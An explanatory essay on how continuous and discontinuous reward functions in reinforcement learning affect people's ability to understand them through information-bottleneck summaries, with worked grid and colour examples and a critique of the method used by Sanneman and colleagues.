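# Continuous and discontinuous reward functions: how the shape of a reward affects what people can infer about it

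## Reward functions, continuity and what a person needs to infer

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving a score. The reward function sets the score by assigning a number to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent acts to collect as high a total as it can. Robots and driving software learn this way, and developers also use reward functions to tune large language models from human feedback. People who work with an agent often want to know what it is trying to achieve, but a complete reward function can be too long or complicated to read, so they tend to need a summary.

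Some reward functions change gradually from one situation to the next, and others jump. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, gave people summaries of both kinds and tested what they understood. They reported some evidence that gradually changing rewards, which they call continuous, are better suited to summarising, and left the question to future work. Their claim needs careful interpretation because "continuous" has a looser meaning on a small grid than in mathematics.

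### States, features and policies

A state describes the agent's situation. For a robot on a grid, it may be just the cell the robot occupies, while for a car it includes the car's position and speed and the positions of everything nearby. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A reward can depend on the action as well as the state, though in the experiments of Sanneman and colleagues it depends only on the state.

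Designers rarely write down a number for every state. They choose features, which are measurable properties of a state, and give each one a weight:

R(s) = w·Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here Φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a driving reward with eight weighted features and a constant. Forward speed, in metres per second, has weight 1. A collision feature drops from 0 to −1 on impact and has weight 200. A speeding feature drops from 0 to −1 when the car exceeds 8 m/s and has weight 10. There are smaller terms for steering and for drifting from the centre of the lane, and the constant subtracts 0.1 at every step. A car going straight down the middle of an empty lane therefore receives 7.9 − 0.1 = 7.8 per step at 7.9 m/s, but 8.1 − 10 − 0.1 = −2.0 at 8.1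 m/s.

That sum is linear in its features and still falls by almost ten points over a change of 0.2 m/s. A linear form does not make a reward smooth, because the reward jumps whenever a feature jumps.

### Measuring how fast a reward changes

The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, which Asadi and colleagues define for any function between spaces that have a notion of distance. For a reward it is the largest value, over all pairs of states, of

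|R(s₁) − R(s₂)| / d(s₁, s₂)

where d is the distance between the two states. Call it K. If K is 2, then moving one unit can change the reward by at most 2, and moving half a unit by at most 1. Where states form a continuum, a reward with a jump has no finite K: take pairs ever closer together on either side of the jump, and the distance shrinks towards zero while the difference in reward does not.

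Different cells on a grid are at least one step apart, so every reward on a finite grid has a finite K and is, strictly speaking, continuous. When people call a grid reward discontinuous, they mean that K is large, which is a matter of degree.

The grid version is also easy to compute. If distance is the number of moves up, down, left or right (the Manhattan distance), K is the largest difference in reward between two neighbouring cells. A chain of n steps connects any two cells n moves apart, and each step changes the reward by at most K, so their rewards differ by at most nK. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) uses a related measure, the modulus of continuity, which is the largest change between states no more than a given distance apart. When that distance is one step, the modulus equals K.

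The largest difference between neighbouring cells can be misleading without the average. For example, a 5×5 grid might have reward 0 everywhere except for one cell away from the edge, worth −1. The largest difference is 1, but only four of the grid's 40 pairs of neighbours include that cell, so the average is 0.1. A grid of random rewards could have the same largest difference but almost no flat areas, and its average would then be higher.

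### Four example rewards

Sanneman and colleagues built one continuous and one discontinuous reward in each of two settings, a 5×5 grid and a set of colours.

The Manhattan grid is the continuous one. Cell (1,3) is worth +1, and the reward falls by 0.33 for each step away from it. With both coordinates running from 0 to 4, the values are:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
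| y = 0 | −0.32 | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| y = 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.65 |
| y = 2 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| y = 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| y = 4 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.32 |

Each move to a neighbouring cell takes the robot one step closer to the peak or one step further from it, so the rewards in all 40 neighbour pairs differ by exactly 0.33, and the largest difference equals the average.

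On the random grid, each cell's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Neighbouring rewards differ by about 0.67 on average, twice the Manhattan figure. A quarter of neighbour pairs should differ by more than 1, and roughly three in ten should differ by less than 0.33. The grid therefore has some gentle stretches, but they arise by chance, and knowing one cell's reward does not help a person predict the reward next to it.

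The colour rewards apply to 122 colours from a survey of colour naming. Screens make each colour by mixing red, green and blue, with each amount measured here on a scale from 0 to 1. The continuous colour reward equals the amount of blue, whatever the amounts of red and green, so K is 1 along the blue scale.

The discontinuous colour reward cuts the same scale into eight equal bins and gives each a fixed reward:

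| Blue from | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Sanneman and colleagues chose the values so that nearly identical colours would have different rewards. For example, a blue value of 0.124 has a reward of 0.5, while 0.126 has a reward of −0.5. The average jump between adjacent bins is about 0.96, and the largest, at 0.625, spans the full range from 1 to −1. The reward is constant within each bin, so this kind of discontinuity differs from that of the random grid, where almost every step changes the reward.

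The two colour rewards also differ in range. The continuous one runs from 0 to 1 and the binned one from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.2 is a fifth of the first range and a tenth of the second. Comparing their raw errors therefore mixes the effect of shape with the effect of scale. The two grid rewards cover nearly the same range, so they don't have this problem.

Continuity also depends on how distance is measured. If the designer had used each colour's bin as the feature and treated any two bins as equally far apart, colours in different bins would never be close to each other, and the jump at 0.125 would no longer count as a discontinuity. But people looking at colour patches don't have that feature, so the distance that matters for human understanding is the one they perceive.

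### Where robot rewards jump

Jumps in reward are common in robotics, and collisions are the clearest example. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest safety term in driving rewards as a fixed penalty if the car hits something and zero otherwise. They point out that this gives a scrape at walking pace the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and gives no penalty for a near miss. They recommend keeping a collision penalty but adding a graded term that grows with risk, for example as the time to impact gets shorter.

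Robots that move among pedestrians already tend to have such a mixture. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) use a penalty that starts at zero when the robot is 0.2 m from a person and rises steadily as the gap closes. It reaches only 0.025 per step just short of contact, then jumps to 0.5 at contact, twenty times as much. The penalty for touching an obstacle is 0.05, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a reward with much the same shape but larger numbers. It ramps down to −2.5 over the last 0.25 m, drops to −20 on contact, and is +10 at the goal. All the works surveyed in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) include a collision penalty, an arrival reward and a penalty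 for coming uncomfortably close.

A goal bonus is an upward jump in the reward. It can be given in stages. For example, one driving reward in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues includes bonuses at 40% and 60% of the route as well as at the goal.

A

 penalty for speeding can be continuous or discontinuous. The flat penalty at 8 m/s is discontinuous. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) instead divides the excess speed by the limit and squares the result, which is continuous. With a limit of 8 m/s, a car travelling at 8.1 m/s loses about 0.00016 before weighting, and a car travelling at 16 m/s loses 1. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the driving papers they reviewed penalise speeding by degree, so the continuous version seems to be the common one. A person who assumes that the reward drops suddenly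 at the speed limit would often be wrong.

These rewards look more like the flat grid with one pit than like the random grid, because they are smooth across most states and drop sharply in a few well-marked places. Noise in every cell is a useful extreme for an experiment, but designers don't usually write rewards that way.

### What a person may need to infer

A warehouse worker who shares an aisle with a delivery robot may want to know how good or bad a particular spot is under the robot's reward, whether keeping clear of people matters more to the outcome than arriving on time, or only which way the robot will go. These are separate things to infer (the reward of a state, the order of importance and the agent's behaviour), and a person can get one right and another wrong.

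Suppose the robot must cross the grid from one corner to the opposite corner by one of the 70 shortest paths, each of which covers nine cells, counting both ends. Adding 0.5 to every cell's reward raises each path's total by 4.5, so the best path stays the best. Someone who believed the inflated rewards would be wrong about the value of all 25 cells but would still rank them correctly and predict the robot's route.

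But a perfect ranking of the cells doesn't determine which route the robot takes. Suppose cell A has a higher reward than cell B, B has a higher reward than cell C, and the robot can pass through either A and C or two cells with the same reward as B. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and −0.9, the path through A and C earns 0.1 and the other earns 1.0. If C's reward is 0.3 instead, the totals are 1.3 and 1.0, so the robot switches to the path through A and C even though the ranking is the same.

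Even exact knowledge of the reward can leave an agent's behaviour hard to foresee, because the agent's choices depend on all the reward it will collect later. A smooth reward can produce a long-run value that changes sharply between nearby states. In an example from Harder and Peitz, the state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals that number, and each step raises the state to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that starts at 1 stays there and collects a discounted total of 10. An agent that starts at 0.99 moves towards 0 and collects about 6.5, although its starting reward is only 0.01 lower.

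Sanneman and colleagues tested two of the three inferences. In their feature ranking test, they compared a person's ordering of cells or colours with the true ordering. In their best demonstration test, the person drew a path, and they scored it by the true reward it collected. Neither test required the person to give a number for the reward of a single state.

### Why a summary, and what kind

The obvious alternative is to show a person the whole reward function. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe three problems with this. The function may have too many features to keep in mind. The features may mean nothing to a person, as happens when a neural network has learned them. Even a person who understands every feature and weight may fail to turn them into a plan.

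A person most needs to infer an agent's reward when she is also teaching the agent. Sanneman and Shah describe an agent that tries to learn what its human partner wants, where the partner teaches better if she can see what the agent has got wrong. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tests a version of this with a real robot arm. Before people give corrective demonstrations, the arm either offers no context, acts out its current reward, or names in plain language the feature it is uncertain about.

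One kind of summary is an abstraction, which sorts the states into groups, or regions, and gives each region a single reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses a function h that maps each step the agent can take to its abstraction. Any reward defined on the abstractions must then give the same number to all steps that share one, and the same holds for states when h maps states instead. Sanneman and colleagues showed their participants an example that divides the 25 cells into five regions, with rewards of +1 at the upper left, +0.5 at the upper right, 0 along the middle row, −0.5 at the lower left and −1 at the lower right. The reader has to remember five numbers instead of 25, but the summary omits any difference between cells within a region.

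A region can include cells that aren't connected. On the Manhattan grid, cells (0,2) and (3,3) both have a reward of 0.34 though they lie on different sides of the peak, so a summary can group them without losing accuracy. Dividing the grid into vertical strips would make the summary easier to describe but much worse at predicting this reward. Choosing between such groupings means balancing the detail an abstraction keeps against the error it makes, and information theory has a standard way to make this trade-off.

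## Compressing a reward into a few regions

The information bottleneck is a method for summarising one quantity while keeping whatever helps to predict another. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999, and Sanneman and colleagues used it to build the summaries they showed to people. In their version, X is the agent's state, Y is the reward in that state, and Z is the region containing the state. Z is the bottleneck because the person sees only the regions and has to work out the reward from them.

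### Counting information in bits

The method measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For a quantity whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of the 25 cells, its position has an entropy of log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits.

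Mutual information, written I, is how much the entropy of one quantity falls when a person learns another. In *The deterministic information bottleneck*, Strouse and Schwab (2016) note that it assumes no particular form for the relationship between the two quantities, whereas ordinary correlation usually assumes one, such as a straight line.

Suppose a summary divides the grid into one region of 11 cells and another of 14. A person who learns that the robot is in the smaller region still doesn't know which of the 11 cells it occupies, which leaves 3.46 bits of uncertainty. The larger region leaves 3.81 bits. The average, weighted by how often the robot is in each region, is 3.65 bits. She started with 4.64 bits of uncertainty, so learning the region gave her 0.99 bits of information about the robot's position. This quantity is I(X;Z), the complexity of the summary.

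Complexity depends on the sizes of the regions as well as their number. Splitting the grid into one cell and the other 24 also makes two regions, but the complexity is only 0.24 bits because the robot is nearly always in the large one. The positions of the cells make no difference, so a region of 11 scattered cells gives the same complexity as a region of 11 cells in a block.

The other quantity in the calculation is the informativeness of the summary, I(Y;Z), which is the number of bits of information the region gives about the reward.

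### The trade-off

The bottleneck method looks for the regions that maximise

I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

The number β sets how much each bit of complexity counts against a summary. At β = 0 complexity isn't penalized, so a summary that lists every cell separately is as good as any other that gives the exact reward. As β increases, extra detail has to give the person more information about the reward to justify including it. Above β = 1 the best summary puts everything in one region, because she can't learn more about the reward from a region than she learns about the state.

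(The literature is inconsistent about where β goes. Strouse and Schwab attach it to the informativeness term, so in their formula a higher β means more detail. A β of 0.5 in the formula above corresponds to 2 in theirs.)

The original method gives soft groupings. A cell might belong to region A with probability 0.7 and to region B with probability 0.3, which would be awkward to draw on a map. Strouse and Schwab proposed a deterministic version that replaces I(X;Z) with H(Z), the entropy of the regions themselves. The two are related by

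I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

where H(Z|X) is the randomness in assigning a state to a region. The original formula subtracts this randomness from the cost and so encourages it. Without the subtraction, each state goes to exactly one region. For groupings of this kind H(Z|X) is zero, so the two measures of complexity agree. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) describes the result as hard clustering and adds a simple way to limit complexity, which is to cap the number of regions. Eight regions can never have an entropy above 3 bits.

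Strouse and Schwab find the regions with an algorithm that starts with as many regions as there are states. For each state, the algorithm scores every region, giving higher scores to regions that are larger and to those whose mix of rewards is closer to the state's own. It assigns each state to its highest-scoring region, recalculates the regions' sizes and mixes, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. A region that loses all its states never regains any, so the number of regions in use never increases.

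Sanneman and colleagues used an existing solver, embo, a free Python package that Piasini, Filipowicz and colleagues (2021) describe in *Embo*. It takes either paired observations of X and Y or a table of each pair's probability, and solves the problem for a range of β values. A setting called alpha determines which of the method's two versions runs. According to the package's documentation, PyPI's *EMBO*, the default is the original, soft version, and setting alpha to 0 gives the deterministic one.

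### Measuring the error in the reward

Informativeness does not measure how far wrong a person's idea of the reward will be. For that, Sanneman and colleagues use distortion, the mean squared error:

D = average over all states of (predicted reward − true reward)²

Predicting the average reward in each region gives the smallest squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 0.66 adds as much as four errors of 0.33. With only one region, the distortion equals the variance of the reward, and a finer summary can be judged by how much of that variance it removes.

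In the preprint, they explain that they prefer distortion because informativeness doesn't account for some wrong predictions being better than others. For example, mistaking a reward of 0.67 for 0.66 is harmless.

### The two grids

Grouped by distance from the peak, the cells of the Manhattan grid divide as follows:

| Distance from peak | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
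| Reward | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.32 | −0.65 | −0.98 |
| Number of cells | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Seven regions, one for each distance, therefore reproduce the reward exactly. Their complexity is 2.54 bits, a little over half of the 4.64 bits needed to identify the cell. Fewer regions mean some error. For each number of regions, the next table gives the grouping with the lowest distortion:

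| Regions | Distances in each region | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–6 | 0 | 0.227 | 0% |
| 2 | 0–2, 3–6 | 0.99 | 0.072 | 68% |
| 3 | 0–1, 2–3, 4–6 | 1.50 | 0.034 | 85% |
| 4 | 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 | 1.85 | 0.018 | 92% |
| 5 | 0–1, 2, 3, 4, 5–6 | 2.28 | 0.006 | 97% |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5–6 | 2.43 | 0.003 | 99% |
| 7 | each distance alone | 2.54 | 0 | 100% |

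Two regions remove 68% of the variance and take 0.99 bits. Going from three regions to seven adds slightly more than that and removes only the last 15%. Two or three regions therefore seem like a good choice for a person who has little time or is busy with something else.

But using only two regions distorts the reward. Their average rewards are 0.52 and −0.27, so the summary gives the peak about half its true value. It also creates a jump that the real reward does not have. Cells at distances 2 and 3, which lie on opposite sides of the boundary, differ by 0.33 in the real reward but by 0.79 in the summary.

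The random grid has 25 different rewards. An exact summary needs 25 regions and 4.64 bits, so it is no shorter than the full list.

The random grid is much harder to compress only when the summary must be exact. If the 25 values were evenly spaced, putting the 12 highest in one region and the 13 lowest in the other would remove 75% of the variance with a complexity of 1.00 bit. This is slightly better than the result for the Manhattan grid with two regions. Results for real random draws would vary around that figure. The regions would be scattered across the grid, which matters to a person reading the map but does not affect complexity or distortion.

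The discontinuous colour reward has eight values, so eight regions reproduce it exactly in at most 3 bits. An exact summary of the continuous colour reward would need 6.93 bits if all 122 colours had different amounts of blue. The number of bits depends on how many different values the reward takes and how often each occurs, and a discontinuous reward can take fewer values than a continuous one.

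### When rewards are only labels

The groupings in the table minimise squared error. The bottleneck formula might produce different ones, because mutual information does not depend on how far apart two rewards are.

Each cell on the grid has one exact reward, so I(Y;Z) depends only on which cells have equal rewards and how the regions divide them up. Replacing the seven reward values with seven different names would leave every term in the formula the same, because the formula doesn't use the distance between rewards. The difference between 0.66 and 0.67 counts the same as the difference between 0.66 and −1.

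Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, worked out what follows when Y is an exact function of X. One result is that changing β does not produce summaries of different sizes. It's easy to see why for hard regions on the Manhattan grid. As long as cells with equal rewards stay together, knowing the reward is enough to know the region, and so informativeness equals complexity. The formula then reduces to

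(1 − β) × complexity

For any β below 1, this score is highest when complexity is highest, so the seven-region summary scores best. At β = 0.5, seven regions score 1.27, two regions score 0.49 and one region scores 0. At β = 0.9, the scores are 0.25, 0.10 and 0. At β = 1 all three score 0, and above 1 the single region scores best. No value of β makes the two-region summary score higher than both the others. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove the general result for soft groupings and for Strouse and Schwab's deterministic version.

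They also saw this in practice when they trained a neural network with a bottleneck on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, where each image has one correct label. As they varied β, they found only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster for each of the ten digits, or all the images in one cluster.

They fix this by squaring the complexity term. For hard regions the formula becomes complexity − β × complexity², which is largest when complexity equals 1/(2β). With β set to 0.505, the highest-scoring summaries have a complexity of 0.99 bits. On the digits, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 reduced the number of clusters from ten to six, three and one.

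This produces summaries of different sizes, but not necessarily sensible ones. For example, another two-region summary of the Manhattan grid puts the cells at distances 2 and 4 in one region and the rest in the other. The regions again have 11 and 14 cells, so complexity and informativeness are both still 0.99 bits, and the original formula and the squared one each give this grouping the same score as before. But its average rewards are 0.04 and 0.10, and it removes less than half a per cent of the variance, so a person who studied it would learn almost nothing about where the robot does well.

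In Kolchinsky and colleagues' example with photographs, if the categories are of equal size, grouping border collies with golden retrievers is no better under the deterministic bottleneck than grouping them with teapots. Their digit experiment had the same problem. With three clusters, one solution gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight together, and repeated runs gave different groupings.

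A soft summary can give the exact reward 39% of the time and be blank otherwise. Like the two sensible regions, this summary has 0.99 bits of complexity and 0.99 bits of informativeness, so they score equally under the original bottleneck, although it removes only 39% of the variance and the regions remove 68%. The deterministic version also penalises the randomness in whether the summary is blank, which raises the penalty to about 1.95 bits.

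### Bringing closeness back in

There are at least three ways to make similar rewards count as similar.

The designer can add noise to the reward, for example by giving each cell its stated value with probability 1/2 and a value one step higher or one step lower with probability 1/4 each. A cell with a stated reward of 0.34 could then have 0.67, 0.34 or 0.01, and a cell with a stated reward of 0.01 could have 0.34, 0.01 or −0.32. These two distributions overlap by half. The first overlaps by a quarter with the distribution for a cell at −0.32, and not at all with the one for a cell at −0.65. The bottleneck forms regions by comparing these distributions, so the overlap favours grouping neighbouring values. The noise has to be substantial. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if the reward is only slightly uncertain, the original problems remain in approximate form. By choosing the amount of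 noise, the designer also chooses how close two rewards have to be to count as similar.

Binning is simpler. The designer might round the Manhattan rewards so that distances 0 and 1 share a label, as do 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, with 6 in a bin of its own. The labels are still exact, so for every β between 0 and 1 the best hard summary is the four bins. In effect, the designer chooses the regions by choosing the bin width. Binning also doesn't make rewards on either side of a bin boundary any more alike. For example, 0.34 shares a label with 0.01 but not with 0.67, though it differs from both by 0.33.

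The most direct way is to put squared error into the objective. This belongs to rate-distortion theory, which studies how few bits a description needs if its error has to stay below a given limit. Strouse and Schwab note that the bottleneck's solution also solves a rate-distortion problem in which the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. With exact rewards, this divergence is infinite between a cell and any region that lacks the cell's exact reward, even when the region's rewards are so close to it that the squared error is small.

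The objective would then be to minimise distortion plus a penalty for each bit. With a penalty of 0.05 per bit, the total for the three-region summary in the table is 0.034 + 0.075 = 0.109. The single region totals 0.227 and the exact summary 0.127, so a summary of intermediate size now has a lower total than either extreme. The nonsensical grouping of distances 2 and 4 totals 0.275, more than twice the total for the sensible pair of regions with the same complexity.

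### How Sanneman and colleagues built their regions

It isn't clear which of these routes, if any, Sanneman and colleagues took. They numbered the 25 cells, paired each with its reward, and passed the resulting table of probabilities to embo. They did the same with the 122 colours. They don't describe adding noise, rounding the continuous rewards or using a squared-error objective. They refer to the deterministic bottleneck in the preprint but only to "an existing IB solver" in the version published in 2024, and they don't give the alpha setting in either. Their released code should show which method they used.

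The paper says that the formula groups features with similar rewards as β increases. With exact rewards this doesn't follow, for the reasons Kolchinsky and colleagues give. Yet the paper's summaries look as they would if the closeness of rewards did matter. They ranged from one region to eight, and for the continuous colour reward the regions were evenly spaced along the blue scale with little distortion. So closeness probably entered the calculation somewhere, perhaps in a step the paper leaves out. An algorithm that stops before reaching the best solution could also return groupings of intermediate size, but there would be less reason to expect even spacing.

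The uncertainty most affects the claim that the regions Sanneman and colleagues built from the true reward are "reward-optimal". The bottleneck formula alone doesn't guarantee that these regions have the lowest possible distortion for their complexity, as the term might suggest. The comparison with people's answers is safer, because Sanneman and colleagues measured distortion separately after building the regions, using squared error against the true reward. The measurement therefore describes the map people saw, however that map was produced. The experiment also needed maps that were equally complex but differed in distortion, and the researchers obtained these by building some regions to predict other targets, such as a cell's column.

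### Colour names and human categories

Sanneman and colleagues had a reason to expect that bottleneck summaries would suit people. They cite 2018 research by Noga Zaslavsky and others, which found that the colour words of many languages are close to optimal by the bottleneck standard, meaning that they give the listener nearly as much accuracy as their level of complexity allows. A language with few colour words is easy to use but leaves the listener less sure which shade the speaker meant. Adding a word such as "crimson" to a language that has "red" makes the speaker's meaning more precise but also makes the language more complex.

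They cite similar findings for names of animals and household objects, for pronouns and for grammatical markers. People seem to make a related trade-off when they sketch, keeping the details that show what an object does at the expense of visual likeness. If people already divide up the world this way, an explanation that does the same might be easy to understand.

The colour findings support the general idea that people use compressed categories, but they are weaker evidence about reward summaries. Colour words developed over generations, and speakers practise them from childhood. Participants in the experiment had to learn a new set of regions from a heat map, during a survey that took 28 minutes on average for colours and about 20 for the grids.

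Reward regions also differ from English colour categories such as "red" because they group states by similar reward rather than similar appearance. Under the continuous colour reward, pure red, pure yellow and black contain no blue, so they all have a reward of 0 and belong in the same region. White contains as much blue as pure blue does, so those two belong together at the other end of the scale. No common colour word covers either group, so a person who relied on her ordinary colour categories would often sort colours into the wrong regions.

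## Why jumps in the reward make a summary harder

The bottleneck puts black and yellow in the same region because it has no information about which colours look alike. It also has no information about which grid cells are adjacent, because Sanneman and colleagues numbered the cells arbitrarily. They chose the random grid as a case where neighbouring cells don't necessarily "form natural abstraction groups", but whether cells are neighbours doesn't affect how the solver groups them.

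### Shuffling the cells

Cutting the Manhattan grid into 25 squares and putting them back in a random order keeps the same rewards, each in the same number of cells. Any grouping of the old cells therefore has a counterpart on the new grid, with the same number of cells and the same rewards in each region. Complexity and distortion depend only on these numbers and rewards, so the best trade-off between them stays the same. For example, two regions with a complexity of 0.99 bits still remove 68% of the variance.

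The shuffled reward is much less continuous, though. Its neighbouring cells differ by 0.55 on average instead of 0.33, and two neighbours can differ by as much as 1.98.

This matters when someone has to draw or describe the regions. On the original grid, the 11 cells of the better region form one patch around the peak, and the other 14 cells are also connected. The border between the regions separates 10 of the grid's 40 pairs of neighbours. On a shuffled grid, it separates between 20 and 21 pairs on average, because cells from the two regions are mixed together.

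A speaker could describe the original patch as "every cell within two moves of (1,3)". With 25 possible centres and seven possible distances, there are 175 such descriptions, so picking one takes log₂ 175 ≈ 7.5 bits. The shuffled patch usually follows no such rule, so the speaker has to specify which 11 of the 25 cells are in it. There are 4,457,400 possible sets of 11 cells, so picking one takes about 22.1 bits.

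Giving the person the map takes 7.5 or 22.1 bits. The 0.99 bits of complexity are a separate measure, calculated as if she already knows the map. The bottleneck formula leaves out the bits needed to give her the map, and jumps in the reward tend to increase that number.

Strouse and Schwab (2017) ran into the same problem in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* when they tried to group points by position. With exact locations as the target, each point ends up in its own cluster, however close its neighbours are. They replaced each location with a bell-shaped spread whose width determines what counts as near, which is similar to adding noise to the reward. In a data set with two clusters close together and a third further away, their method for choosing the number of clusters favoured three clusters when the width was 2 and two when it was 8.

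A designer could do something similar on a grid by building regions that predict both a cell's reward and its blurred position. These regions would tend to be more compact, but distortion would probably increase.

Distance on a map is meaningful to the person reading it, but for some purposes it's useful to leave geometry out. *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) contrasts the bottleneck with traditional methods that rely on arbitrary measures of distance.

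### One threshold for each colour reward

The two colour rewards show what happens when the regions have to be easy to state. The figures below assume that the blue values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The study's 122 colours won't fit this exactly, so the figures are calculations from the two reward functions, not results from the experiment.

The simplest useful summary is one threshold and the average reward on each side of it. For the continuous reward, the best threshold is 0.5, which gives averages of 0.25 and 0.75 and reduces the variance by 75%, from 1/12 to 1/48.

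The eight-bin reward has a variance of 0.460. Its best threshold is 0.625, after the fifth bin. The five bins below it average 0.35 and the three above it average −0.5. Splitting there reduces the variance by only 37%, to 0.291. Splitting at the next best bin boundary, 0.875, reduces it by 19%.

Grouping the bins by value works much better. If one region contains the five bins with rewards of 0 or more and the other the three negative bins, the averages are 0.5 and −0.75, and the summary removes 80% of the variance. Both summaries put five bins in one region and three in the other, so both have a complexity of 0.95 bits, and the bottleneck formula gives them the same score.

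But the value-based regions are awkward to describe. As blue increases, they alternate between high and low in six runs, separated by five thresholds: 0.125, 0.25, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. A person can easily remember that blue values above 0.5 are good, but would struggle to remember all five thresholds.

The next table gives the share of variance removed by the best summary of each size. In the first two columns of percentages, each region must be an unbroken stretch of the blue scale. In the last column, a region can combine separate stretches.

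| Regions | Continuous reward, unbroken | Eight-bin reward, unbroken | Eight-bin reward, grouped by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 37% | 80% |
| 3 | 89% | 62% | 92% |
| 4 | 94% | 72% | 95% |
| 5 | 96% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

If each region must be one unbroken stretch, the eight-bin reward needs five regions to do better than the continuous reward does with two. If a region can combine separate stretches, the eight-bin reward is slightly easier to compress than the continuous one at every size in the table.

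### How the error shrinks with smaller regions

Continuity helps because a continuous reward varies little within a small enough region. Cohen and Mirebeau (2011), in *Adaptive and anisotropic piecewise polynomial approximation*, begin with a single region. The number that summarizes it with the smallest worst error is halfway between the region's highest and lowest rewards, and that error is half the difference between them.

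Suppose a state has d features, each running from 0 to 1, and someone divides the space of states into n equal cubes. Each cube has sides of length 1/n^(1/d), and its opposite corners are √d times that far apart. If K is the reward's Lipschitz constant, the rewards within a cube differ by at most K times the distance between opposite corners. Half of that gives the bound:

worst error ≤ K√d / (2n^(1/d))

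The continuous colour reward depends on one feature and has K = 1, so with eight equal regions the summary is never wrong by more than 1/16. Cohen and Mirebeau prove that for a smooth reward of one feature, the worst error with n equal regions approaches half the steepest slope divided by n as n grows, so equal regions can't do better than this in the long run.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With K = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 takes 10 regions for one feature, 225 for two, 5,832 for three and about 10¹⁵ for ten. So continuity alone doesn't make a reward easy to summarise. The colours have three features, but the continuous reward doesn't depend on red or green, which helps keep the summary short as much as its smoothness does.

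The bound doesn't hold for a region that includes a jump in the reward. If the jump has height J, the single reward assigned to the region is wrong by at least J/2 somewhere, however small the region is. For example, the eight-bin reward falls from 1 to −1 at a blue value of 0.625. Even if a region covered only the values from 0.624 to 0.626, its assigned reward would be wrong by at least 1 on one side of the jump.

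When a reward has a jump, the mean squared error still falls as regions shrink, because fewer states share a region with the jump, but it falls more slowly than for a smooth reward. With eight equal regions and a reward that rises by 1 in total, the mean squared error is 0.0013 if the reward rises steadily and 0.031, or 24 times as large, if it rises in a single jump in the middle of one region. Doubling the number of regions cuts the error to a quarter for the steady reward, but only to a half for the reward with a jump if the jump is still in the middle of a region.

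With two or more features, the shape of the border where the reward jumps also matters. *Sparse Monte Carlo method for nonlocal diffusion problems* (2019) gives a bound for a function that equals 1 inside a region and 0 outside. If the cells have width h, the number that touch the border grows roughly as 1/h^β, where β measures how ragged the border is. With d features, each cell has volume h^d, so the mean squared error shrinks roughly as h^(d−β).

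On a flat map, d is 2, and halving the width of the cells creates four times as many of them. If the border is a smooth curve, β is 1 and this halves the error. If the border is so ragged that β is 1.9, it reduces the error by only about 7%. The reduction approaches zero as β approaches 2.

### Jumps that cost little

These errors arise when the designer draws regions without accounting for where the jumps are. If the designer can put a region's border exactly on a jump, the error from that jump disappears. A reward with a single step, such as the flat speeding penalty at 8 m/s, needs only one threshold for an exact summary.

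Cohen and Mirebeau show that when the designer can choose the borders, the error depends on the reward's total variation rather than its steepest slope. Total variation is the sum of the sizes of all the reward's rises and falls, including jumps. With n well-placed regions on a single scale, the worst error is at most the total variation divided by 2n.

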